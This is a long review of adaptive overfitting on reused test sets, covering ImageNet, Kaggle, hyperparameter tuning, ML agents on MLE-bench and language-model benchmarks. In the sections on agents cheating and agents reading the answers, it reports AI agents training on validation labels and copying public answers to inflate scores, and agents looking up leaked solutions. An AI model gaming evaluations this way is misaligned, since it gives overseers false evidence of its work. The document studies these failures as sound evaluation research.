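The bound for models chosen in advance adds up each model's chance of getting a misleading score. This sum overstates the chance that any score is misleading if the same test items skew many models' scores at once. If 1,000 entrants submit copies of one model, the sum is 1,000 times that model's risk, but the real risk is the same as for a single copy, because all the copies get the same score.

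In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues measured how similar real models are. For each of the 2,145 pairs formed by 66 ImageNet models, they calculated how often the two models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong. If models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, they would agree on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the images. That share averages 62% over these pairs, but the actual average was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

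To make use of this agreement, they rearranged the sum. For errors in one direction it becomes:

chance that any model is off by ε or more ≤ (chance that model 1 is off by ε − t or more) + (for each other model, the chance that it is off by ε or more while model 1 is off by less than ε − t)

Here t is a small margin, chosen to make the total as low as possible. If another model's score is off by ε and model 1's is off by less than ε − t, the errors in the two scores must differ by more than t. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can cause this difference. With 85% agreement on 50,000 images, there are 7,500 such images, compared with 19,000 at 62% agreement.

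Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of population accuracy. They assumed every model had the average accuracy of 75.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the models' accuracy, would allow only about 550 models. The standard calculation, which includes accuracy but ignores similarity between models, allows 257,397. Including similarity raises that roughly fourfold, to about a million.

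A fourfold gain reduces the margin of error only slightly, because the error grows very slowly with the number of models. For a million models, the margin falls from about 1.05 points of accuracy to 1 point.

Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, 100 million models, by also assuming that every model gets a certain share of easy images right and that models make mistakes independently on the rest. Arora and Zhang object that this independence is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that it isn't exactly true, but argue that any further agreement on the hard images would probably raise the number again. The fourfold gain doesn't depend on the extra assumption.

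The more serious limitation is that all these numbers are for models chosen in advance, while the question is why adaptation did so little harm. With adaptation, the bound has to cover every model the researcher might have built, but it is tighter if a much smaller set of models contains a close match for each of them. By the paper's formula, the bound for 100 adaptive submissions on 50,000 items would fall from about 30 points to about 9 if each model agreed with its match on 98.5% of items, but researchers can't check this for models they never built.

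The closest evidence comes from automated searches on CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a program that uses earlier results to design networks, and compared 20 randomly chosen designs. The designs averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of images on average, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity raised the number of models one could safely test about tenfold. More accurate models make fewer mistakes and so have less room to differ, which can make overfitting harder as a field advances.

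Accuracy can still improve when models mostly agree, since two models that agree on 85% of items can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. But the protection disappears if entrants submit models that have little in common. For example, the random lists in the majority-vote attack agree only as often as expected by chance. Mania and colleagues leave open why image models are so similar and whether models for other tasks are too.

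### With many classes, guessing reveals less

Feldman and colleagues' bound is √(k/(mn)) or k/n for k submissions, m classes and n items. It holds because the scores of random guesses vary less when there are more classes. A list of random answers gets about n/m items right, with a standard deviation of about √(n/m). On 10,000 items, that standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points with two classes and 0.1 points with 100, so an attacker gains less from each list when there are more classes.

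Feldman and colleagues had no efficient attack that reached their upper limit, so they could not say whether the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows in proportion to the number of classes, m, or as fast as m². Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, settled the question with a simple attack. With one submission, the attacker answers "class 1" for every item. If the score is at least 1/m, the attacker keeps those answers, and otherwise switches every answer to "class 2". With more submissions, the attacker divides the items into groups and does much the same in each group. This attack reaches the upper limit apart from logarithmic factors, so the number of submissions needed grows only in proportion to m.

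Adding classes also stops helping once k exceeds about n/m, because the larger of the two terms is then k/n, which doesn't depend on the number of classes. For ImageNet, with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, this happens after about 50 submissions. ImageNet is still better protected than a two-class task of the same size. After 5,200 submissions, the limit on overfitting is about 10 percentage points, compared with 32 for two classes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

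These limits assume an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, but real entrants start with a good model. Feldman and colleagues therefore attacked ImageNet using a standard network that was 75.1% accurate. From the network, they used only its class scores for each image.

| How the attacker used the network | Gain after 5,200 submissions |
|---|---|
| As a first guess about every label | 0.4 points |
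| Also changing answers only on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident | 1.4 points |
| Also choosing only between the network's top two answers | 3.0 points |

The correct label was among the network's top two answers for 85.3% of images, so the attacker could ignore the other 998 classes and still gain. The relevant number of classes is the number of plausible answers left on the hard items, which may be two or three even in a task with 1,000 classes. Still, three points is a small gain from thousands of deliberate submissions, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

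Arora and Zhang doubt that the theory, which uses an artificial distribution of data, explains much about ImageNet. The experiment is a partial answer to their doubt, because the attack gained more as the number of classes to choose from fell. But having many classes can't be the whole explanation, because the Kaggle contests scored by AUC had only two classes and most of them also had small gaps.

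### Analysts who forget

A worst-case analyst remembers every score and uses them all optimally. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied analysts with more limited memory. They represent the analyst's knowledge at step t as a list of numbers, h. Each new score a changes h to ψ(h, a), and the analyst chooses the next model using h alone.

They call an analyst progressive if old knowledge fades. Formally, there is a factor λ below 1 such that, for any two states of knowledge h and h′ and any score a,

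‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

If an analyst's existing knowledge shrinks to a fraction λ of its size at each step, two analysts who start with different knowledge but see the same scores become more alike, and eventually only recent scores affect what they do. Zrnic and Hardt prove that the error after t submissions to a test set of n examples is then at most on the order of √(K log t / n), where K is roughly log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ), ignoring constants and smaller terms. K is about 1 if knowledge halves at each step (λ = 0.5), 22 if it shrinks by a tenth (λ = 0.9) and 458 if it shrinks by a hundredth (λ = 0.99). For a fixed λ, the number of submissions affects this bound only through its logarithm.

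They also consider conservative analysts, who rely on early results and give less and less weight to new ones. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, is conservative in this sense if its steps become smaller over time. For these analysts, the guarantee also requires the organiser to add noise to the scores.

This protection is fragile. Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the last few models and their scores can overfit as much as one who sees everything, because each new model can encode the earlier results. Machine learning research works rather like this, since researchers copy settings and code from published models without knowing which test scores led to them. The guarantees for progressive analysts also require memory of limited precision, because an analyst with unlimited precision could store old results in later decimal places. Zrnic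 and Hardt argue that this requirement is realistic, since computers store numbers with finite precision and people usually look at only the first few digits.

This explanation has only theoretical support. Nobody has measured λ for a research community, and Arora and Zhang consider the idea untestable. They add that it doesn't help researchers notice overfitting when it does happen.

### Short recipes

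Arora and Zhang's own explanation is based on the number of bits needed to describe a model, whereas Dwork and colleagues counted the bits of feedback. If L bits are enough to describe the model, the error in its score on a test set of n examples is at most on the order of √(L/n), however many models the researcher tried.

In the majority-vote attack, a computer can recreate all the random lists from one short seed, but it needs one more bit for each list to know whether to flip the answers. The description of the final submission therefore gets one bit longer with every list, and the possible inflation grows with it. An honest researcher might also try thousands of models, but the one they keep may take only a page to describe, which would limit how much its score could be inflated.

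Arora and Zhang measure the length of a neural network's description by how many bits it would take to explain the training recipe to an imaginary referee. Like Rip van Winkle, who slept for years, the referee knows everything that anyone knew when the test set was created and nothing discovered later. The description leaves out the network's millions of parameters, which would make it very long, because another researcher can train the network again from different random starting values and reach similar accuracy.

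The referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an older technique, but not "use batch normalisation". Batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, came after the ImageNet test set, and it may have become popular partly because it raised scores on that set. The recipe therefore has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

With description length L and test error p̂, the bound is

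population error ≤ p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (L + log₂(C/δ)) / n)

C is the longest description allowed, here 5,000 bits, and δ is the risk that the bound fails, here 5%. The p inside the root is the upper limit itself, so you have to solve the equation for p. Arora and Zhang applied the bound to the top-5 error of two well-known ImageNet networks.

| Network | Test error | Length of recipe | Upper limit on population error |
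|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.5% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.4 to 9.5% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.3% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.1 to 10.4% |

Reuse and chance together can therefore have made ResNet-152's test error at most 3 to 5 points lower than its true error. This rules out severe overfitting, but the limits are too wide to confirm that ResNet-152 is really better than DenseNet-264, whose test error is only 0.8 points higher.

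The ranges in the table come from judgement calls, such as how many bits a word of English takes and whether the referee already knows AlexNet, from which both networks took parts of their training procedure. AlexNet's creators developed it on an earlier ImageNet collection and published the details in a paper due before the 2012 contest began, so the 2012 test images may not have influenced it. If they did, only the longer recipes are valid.

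### Testing the idea with AI agents

No human referee can forget the last ten years, but an AI agent can start afresh with no memory of a particular search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test whether successful strategies really are short. Their experiment works as follows:

1. An agent called the explorer edits a training program, trains a model and receives its score on a validation set, which plays the part of the reused test set. It repeats this up to several hundred times.
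2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a second agent reads the log of the search and sums up the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A third agent, the reproducer, receives only this prompt and the training data. It builds a model without seeing the explorer's code or any scores.
4. The researchers score both models on the validation set, and also on fresh items that no agent has seen.

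Every agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generating images and modelling language. The explorer's scores on fresh items stayed close to its validation scores throughout these runs.

The explorers set 41 records, and the reproducers matched 38 of them, whether the prompt had 32 tokens or 64. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, the explorer built a language model with about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Reproducers did just as well with a 16-token prompt as with longer ones, but much worse with an 8-token prompt, which left out the batch size and other important settings.

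The count of 38 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bertran and colleagues counted any score within 5% of the explorer's as a success. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank prompt reached 91% accuracy and the best models in a related run reached 94%, so a blank prompt would probably have passed. The same is true of the census task. Comparing the reproducers with one another gives better evidence. On the six tasks that Bertran and colleagues checked, reproducers with blank prompts roughly matched the accuracy of the explorer's first model and never came close to that of its later ones, so the short prompts did convey what the explorer had learned.

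The reproducer also differs from Arora and Zhang's referee in already knowing about batch normalisation and every other method that became popular while researchers were reusing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A short prompt therefore limits how much the explorer learned from its own search, but not how much the whole field learned from these test sets over a decade. The fresh images can't show what the field learned either, because they came from the same standard test collections as the validation images. The synthetic gene-expression task avoids this problem because there was no earlier research on its data, and the reproducers matched all four of its records.

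Claude may also have seen some of the validation data during training, which would let information bypass the prompt. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the explorer improved gradually and reproducers did worse when prompts were too short. They acknowledge that data collected after Claude was trained would be a better test.

A short prompt does give a formal guarantee for the reproducer's model, but a weak one. For a prompt of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the error is at most

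√(((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation items, the formula gives about 20 points. It treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including gibberish, so it greatly overstates how much a real prompt can convey.

### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the Ladder. They ran the explorers again and told them only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, these explorers did as well on fresh items as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Exact scores apparently added little, perhaps because the changes that mattered were large enough to beat the previous best.

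One-bit feedback also gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose an explorer makes at most T submissions. The first one always sets a record, so by the time of the j-th record, the history is just a choice of which j − 1 of the other submissions set the rest. The number of possible histories is at most

N = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! · (T − j)!)

and the error of the j-th record is at most √(ln(2N/δ′) / (2n)), where δ′ is the share of the 5% risk assigned to that record. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven records. With 5,000 validation items, the first record is accurate to within 2.4 points. By the seventh there are about 14 million possible histories, but the margin is still only 4.7 points. The same argument with exact scores would give about 20 points.

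A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between scores on the validation data and scores on fresh data were 0 to 1.9 points. The guarantee holds only if the organiser fixes the limits on submissions and records before the search begins.

These results are for a single score, and Allouah and Duchi caution that such experience may not carry over to leaderboards with many criteria.

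### When the agents cheated

A short recipe should not be able to pass on validation gains that come from quirks of the validation items. To test this prediction, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the explorers overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or by adding wrong labels.

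The explorers soon began to train on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh items. Reproducers with prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer at each of those 38. Failure to reproduce therefore identified every case of overfitting, with 6 false alarms among the other 64 records.

This is a weaker test than it appears. The explorers had copied validation data into their training, and the reproducers had no validation data to copy, so they could hardly have matched the inflated scores. The experiment shows that reproduction can expose this kind of cheating. The subtler overfitting that comes from adjusting a model to scores hardly appeared in the ordinary runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reproduction would detect it.

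### Contests without these protections

A contest might ask entrants to decide whether each of 100 models contains a hidden trigger. Such a contest has only two classes, and the entrants' methods may differ so much that their entries agree much less than ImageNet models do. If there is a prize, some entrants also have a reason to save every score and exploit every small gain.

The explanations that rely on entrants forgetting old scores and ignoring small improvements depend most directly on honest intent, because an entrant can drop those habits. Similar models and short recipes are by-products of ordinary model-building, so an attacker who submits random lists produces neither. An honest entrant can lose them too. For example, a program that tries a thousand very different models and combines the ones that raised the score produces a model with a long recipe, whatever its owner intended.

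The many-classes bound, by contrast, holds even against an entrant who is trying to cheat, although knowledge of the task weakens it. One-bit feedback also works against cheats if nobody can get extra feedback through additional accounts, because the organiser enforces it. An organiser could also enforce short recipes by setting a length limit in advance and having someone rebuild the winning entry from its recipe, without access to the test set or its scores. This would be easier in a new contest than on ImageNet, because every method published before the organiser created the test set would count as background knowledge and add almost nothing to the recipe's length.

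Even strict rules give weak guarantees when the test set is small. With 100 items and the same limits of 50 submissions and seven records, one-bit feedback guarantees only that the first record is within 17 points of its true score and the seventh within 33.

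## Do automated tuning and AI agents overfit more than people do?

One might expect automated search to overfit more than people do, because a tuning program can test hundreds of models in the time a person takes to test a few. It also keeps every score and can act on a lead of a hundredth of a point. People forget old results and ignore small gains, which may have helped to protect the benchmarks they reused. No study seems to have compared people and programs directly on the same test set, but researchers have measured how far automated search inflates scores and how often it ends with a worse model.

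### Tuning directly on the test set

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training a model, such as how much each training step may change it. Developers usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is labelled data set aside for such choices. Using the test set for this breaks a textbook rule, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that many researchers do the equivalent. For example, the developers of RoBERTa, a language model, kept the version that scored best on a validation set and then reported its score on the same data.

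To measure the harm, Fregonara and colleagues took eight models on each of five benchmarks and repeated the following experiment 30 times per model:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick one winner by validation score and another by test score.

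This took 36,000 trained models. They defined the gap as

gap = test accuracy of the winner by test score − test accuracy of the winner by validation score

The gap can't be negative, and it is zero when both methods pick the same model. In the table, the run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the validation winner's test accuracy over the 30 repeats. The gap and the noise are averages over the eight models.

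| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Runs with no gap | Gap | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying small photographs | about 11,000 | 48.3% | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | about 1,760 | 20.0% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| MRPC | Judging whether two sentences mean the same | about 750 | 12.9% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
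| MNIST-1D | Classifying simplified digits | about 740 | 41.2% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| RTE | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | about 510 | 25.8% | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |

In nearly all the runs with no gap, both methods had chosen the same hyperparameters. When Fregonara and colleagues increased the number of hyperparameter combinations to 100 for one MNIST-1D model and used much larger data sets, the two methods still chose the same one in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 before.

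The average gap was smaller than the noise for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC. All four exceptions were on MRPC. On the other two benchmarks, the average gap was smaller than the noise for 15 of 16 combinations.

Fregonara and colleagues call the gap adaptive overfitting, but winner's bias describes it better. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the only step that depends on the test scores is picking the highest. They also report that the effect is statistically significant for all 40 combinations, but this shows only that the gap was not nearly always zero. Their test checks whether tuning on the test set wins more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win, and tuning on the test set can never lose.

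The comparison with noise also understates how much an unfair advantage of one point would matter in a contest. Sampling error alone would give about 0.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points for RTE, close to the noise in the table, so most of the table's noise comes from which items happened to land in the test set. Much of that noise would cancel in a contest, because all entrants answer the same items.

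Tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount, so the order of the eight models stayed the same on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places, but the top model never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it.

This only works if every team tunes on the test set. Suppose two teams have equally good models and only one of them does so. With the gap and noise seen on MRPC, and independent noise for the two teams, the team that tuned on the test set would come first about 75% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figure is about 63%. The eight models also differed by several points on most benchmarks, whereas the leaders of a contest may differ by a tenth of a point.

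### When more tuning gives a worse model

An inflated score does no harm to users if the model behind it is still the best one available. Fregonara and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ran the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set. The settings tuned on the test set did about as well there as those tuned on validation data, so tuning on the test set had inflated the score without selecting a worse model.

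Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for cases where the chosen model really was worse. As a search proceeds, the model with the best validation score so far is called the incumbent. A new incumbent always has a better validation score than the last, but its true error may be higher. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as

overtuning = true error of the final incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent so far

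Schneider and colleagues estimate true error on separate test data. To compare tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest improvement from tuning, which is the first model's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent. If the first model has 20% error, a later incumbent reaches 15% and the final one has 16%, overtuning is 1 point and relative overtuning is 0.2, because the search lost a fifth of that improvement. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one tried, which they call severe.

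They applied these definitions to the published records of seven large tuning studies. They excluded about 38.5% of runs because tuning had barely improved the model, and dividing by a tiny gain gives meaningless numbers. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain, and 10% had severe overtuning. Rates varied widely between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

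Schneider and colleagues estimated what made overtuning more likely in one study, which covered ten classification tasks and 14,400 runs of 500 random settings each. The table converts their estimates into odds relative to a baseline, a linear model (the elastic net) tuned on a single validation split of 500 examples.

| Change from the baseline | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
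| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 3.3 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 3.8 |
| CatBoost, a similar method | 5.0 |

Five-fold cross-validation averages the scores from five validation splits, so luck has less influence on the choice of settings. Flexible models did worse than the linear one, although tree-based methods were the most robust in some other studies. The odds of overfitting rose with the number of settings tried, but most of the increase came early in the search.

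Bayesian optimisation is a stronger test of the worry about automation than random search, because it uses the scores so far to predict which settings to try next. In the same study, the odds of any overtuning were about 9% higher with one Bayesian optimisation program than with random search, and 21% higher with another. But when overtuning occurred, it was smaller with both programs, and one of them found clearly better models than random search. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study of 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation inflated validation scores more than random search did but produced slightly better models.

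The two papers differ in tone mainly because they measure different things. Suppose tuning improves a model by one point and further tuning then loses half a point. The loss looks trivial next to run-to-run noise of one or two points, but relative overtuning is 0.5 because half the benefit has gone. Fregonara and colleagues mostly ask whether a benchmark still ranks models correctly, while Schneider and colleagues mostly ask whether a developer ends up with a good model.

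The two studies also differ in scale. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 settings per run and chose among them using at least about 500 items. The hardest cases in the overtuning study had 500 settings and only 100 validation items, a fifth of the 500 examples available. Both papers find larger effects on smaller data sets.

### AI agents on old Kaggle contests

AI agents can change much more than hyperparameters. An agent is a language model that writes a training program, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. Researchers often test agents on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle contests. It splits each contest's training data into new training and test sets, and awards the agent the medal its score would have earned on the human leaderboard.

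Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran agents on 22 of these contests for up to 24 hours each. The agents evaluated each candidate with five-fold cross-validation and submitted the one that scored best. The best system won medals in 47.7% of attempts. The researchers calculated that choosing the final entry by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, and they took this as a sign of systematic overfitting.

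The figure overstates the problem, because it compares the best test score with the test score of the validation winner. Like the gap in the hyperparameter study, it can't be negative, and luck on the test items adds to it even if the agents have not overfitted. Using medals as the measure may exaggerate it further, since a tiny improvement can lift an entry over the medal threshold.

A later paper from mostly the same group, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested the overfitting explanation directly. Their system runs eight agents at once, each on its own graphics processor (GPU), and keeps a shared pool of candidates that the agents refine and combine. It measures them as follows:

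1. Before the search, the system splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for a search set and 10% for a selection set. Every candidate gets the same split.
2. Agents see only the training part. They hand in their programs, and the system scores these on the search set and returns the score.
3. The system uses the search scores to decide which candidates the agents should build on.
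4. When time runs out, it picks the final entry by its score on the selection set, which played no part in the search.

The researchers tested this on 30 MLE-bench contests, with three 72-hour runs per contest. Then they removed one component at a time. The scores below are average percentile ranks, roughly the share of human entrants the system would have beaten. Each has a standard error of about 4 points.

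| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents measure their own candidates | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU in place of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents start from scratch each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Letting agents measure their own work lowered their scores by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 points after 72 hours. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4 points, which do not match its table.) The 24-hour drop was as large as the drop from removing seven of the eight GPUs. Without the hidden evaluation, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

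Choosing the final entry by search score worked almost as well as choosing it by the untouched selection set, and performance on the test data kept rising throughout the search. If the agents had been overfitting the search set, choosing by search score should have done worse, and the gap should have grown over time. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier trouble. When each candidate uses its own random split, one with an easy split can beat a better one, and the agents then build on the worse program. In one case, a bug produced a perfect validation score, which ruined the rest of the search.

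This is good evidence that reusing the search set did little harm, but it does not show what caused the "noise". The new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of lucky splits, bugs and agents gaming the scores they reported. Choosing a candidate because it had a lucky split is still winner's bias, even if no model memorised anything.

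The number of candidates was probably modest too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that, on contests that need heavy computing, a single agent working in sequence can evaluate only 1 to 20 candidates a day. Eight agents working for three days would then evaluate 24 to 480, so these results cannot show whether agents would overfit with tens of thousands. They warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. For now, their result agrees with the search experiments by Bertran and colleagues, where agents' scores held up on fresh data.

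### Medals on the benchmark and medals on Kaggle

Some of the old contests still accept late submissions, so researchers can check MLE-bench medals against Kaggle's own test data. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) did this for six combinations of agent system and language model. The best two won medals in 27% of contests on MLE-bench but only 13% on Kaggle. Another fell from 20% to 7%.

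The percentages are out of 15 contests. Together, the six systems won 18 medals on MLE-bench and 9 on Kaggle, but a system won a medal on both for the same contest in only three cases. Kulibaba and colleagues ran each system once, so the rates for individual systems are very uncertain, but none of the six did better on Kaggle than on MLE-bench.

Kulibaba and colleagues blame the way MLE-bench awards medals. The benchmark scores the agent on items taken from the old training data and compares its score with people's scores on Kaggle's private items. If the private items are harder, the agent gets a medal it did not earn. The small overlap between the two sets of medals also suggests that many of them depended on luck near the threshold. Overfitting is a less likely cause, because an agent that receives no scores from MLE-bench's test set cannot adapt to it.

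Kulibaba and colleagues then tested the systems on 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, and none won a medal. Their own system beat about 14% of human entrants, compared with 47.6% on the older contests. They point out that people in recent contests use outside data and tools that the agents lacked. Contamination could also explain part of the difference, since the language models may have been trained on the winning solutions to the older contests.

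Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports medals in 86% of the 22 contests that Toledo and colleagues used. Toledo and colleagues' own best rate was 47.7%, which rose to 55% when they reran their best agents with newer software. Someone would need to repeat the Kaggle comparison with these newer systems to know how much of the gain carries over.

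Leaks make the newer results harder to trust. Jin and colleagues note that an agent with web access can look up the winning solution to the contest it is being tested on. Blocking that contest by name may not be enough, because a later edition can reuse the same code. The official *MLE-Bench* leaderboard flags some entries for known leakage, including one with a medal rate of 77.8%. It has stopped accepting new submissions.

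Information from other contests can help an agent a lot even without a leak. Jin and colleagues gave an agent advice drawn from 148 contests, and the 12 contests it was then tested on could not have influenced that advice. Its scores improved on all 12, and its average normalised score more than doubled. A medal count therefore cannot show whether an agent copied a leaked solution or learned general lessons from old contests, because either may improve its results sharply.

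### When agents can read the answers

Overfitting through score feedback is slower than copying the labels. In a pilot experiment for *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), a user repeatedly pressed coding agents to raise their score on a public file that included the correct answers. The agents took a shortcut in all ten runs. Their public scores reached 100%, while their average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%.

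*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the larger follow-up study, which covered 34 tasks and 13 agents. The study found 403 runs in which an agent raised the public score through a shortcut without improving on the hidden data, mostly by copying the public answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more often, and agents under more pressure did it sooner. Telling agents not to use the public labels stopped most of this behaviour.

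People also train on data meant for evaluation, as three SQuAD teams did with the development set. But a person usually knows that copying the answers defeats the purpose, while an agent told only to raise the score may need an explicit rule against it. Organisers can avoid relying on such a rule by keeping the labels on their own servers.

### A contest with thousands of machine-made entries

Agents do not seem to overfit much more per submission than other kinds of search, as long as they cannot see the labels. The larger risk for an organiser is that agents can make far more submissions. If 40 independent entries all have a population accuracy of 80%, the best score on 1,000 hidden items will be about 2.7 points too high on average. With 10,000 such entries, it will be about 4.7 points too high. The bias less than doubles with 250 times as many entries, but 4.7 points is still far more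 than a contest winner's usual lead.

Agents built on the same few language models may produce similar entries, which would make the bias smaller. The agent studies did not measure this.

Adapting submissions to earlier scores is more dangerous than simply making many of them, because the worst-case overfitting from adaptation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Submission limits have to apply to the person or company running the agents, because someone with 1,000 agents can make 3,000 submissions a day if each agent is allowed three. Telling agents only whether an entry set a new record would also help, and it had no downside in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues.

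A final round on fresh items would reduce the winner's bias, as AIRA2's separate selection set was meant to. Suppose again that there are 10,000 equally good entries, and that the organiser has 2,000 hidden items. If the organiser scores every entry on all the items, the winning score will be about 3.4 points too high. If the organiser instead uses half the items to pick 20 finalists and the other half to rank those finalists, the winning score will be about 2.3 points too high, even though scores on each half are noisier. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which a separate selection set made models worse because it left less data for tuning. A final round would not have this drawback, because entrants would never have been given the hidden items.

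A final round also makes it practical to inspect the code. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), an economics paper, argues that prizes for scores on a fixed data set reward endless trial and error, which organisers can't easily tell from real innovation because checking thousands of entries by hand costs too much. With only twenty finalists, the organiser can check each entry's code and retrain the model from it before awarding the prize.

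## Are language model leaderboards as reliable?

Entrants to the older image and Kaggle contests mostly trained their models on the same data. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, so the people running a test don't know or control what a model was trained on. Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, makes this point in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Many test questions are also on the web. The commercial stakes are higher too. Hardt notes that technology executives tell shareholders about scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A company can also test dozens of private versions of a model before it publishes one.

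These conditions can distort a leaderboard in several ways, which people often lump together as overfitting.

| Cause | What happens | Effect of fresh questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the test questions or answers in training | The score usually falls |
| Adaptive overfitting | Developers choose models or settings by their scores on the same test | The score falls |
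| Selective reporting | A developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result | Any part of the score due to luck disappears |
| Training on the test task | The model practised on many similar questions, but not on the test questions | The score holds |

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish training on the test task from contamination. A model trained on the task really can answer that kind of question, so its score is not false. But the training can rank it above a better model that has had less of it.

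### Fresh arithmetic questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had memorised it. The paper followed the method of the ImageNet study and introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style.

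People wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers removed another 170 so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because problems with larger numbers are harder for models.

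They also checked that the two sets were alike. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. A test with so few people could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty, but several Claude models also did better on the new problems, so the new problems were probably not harder.

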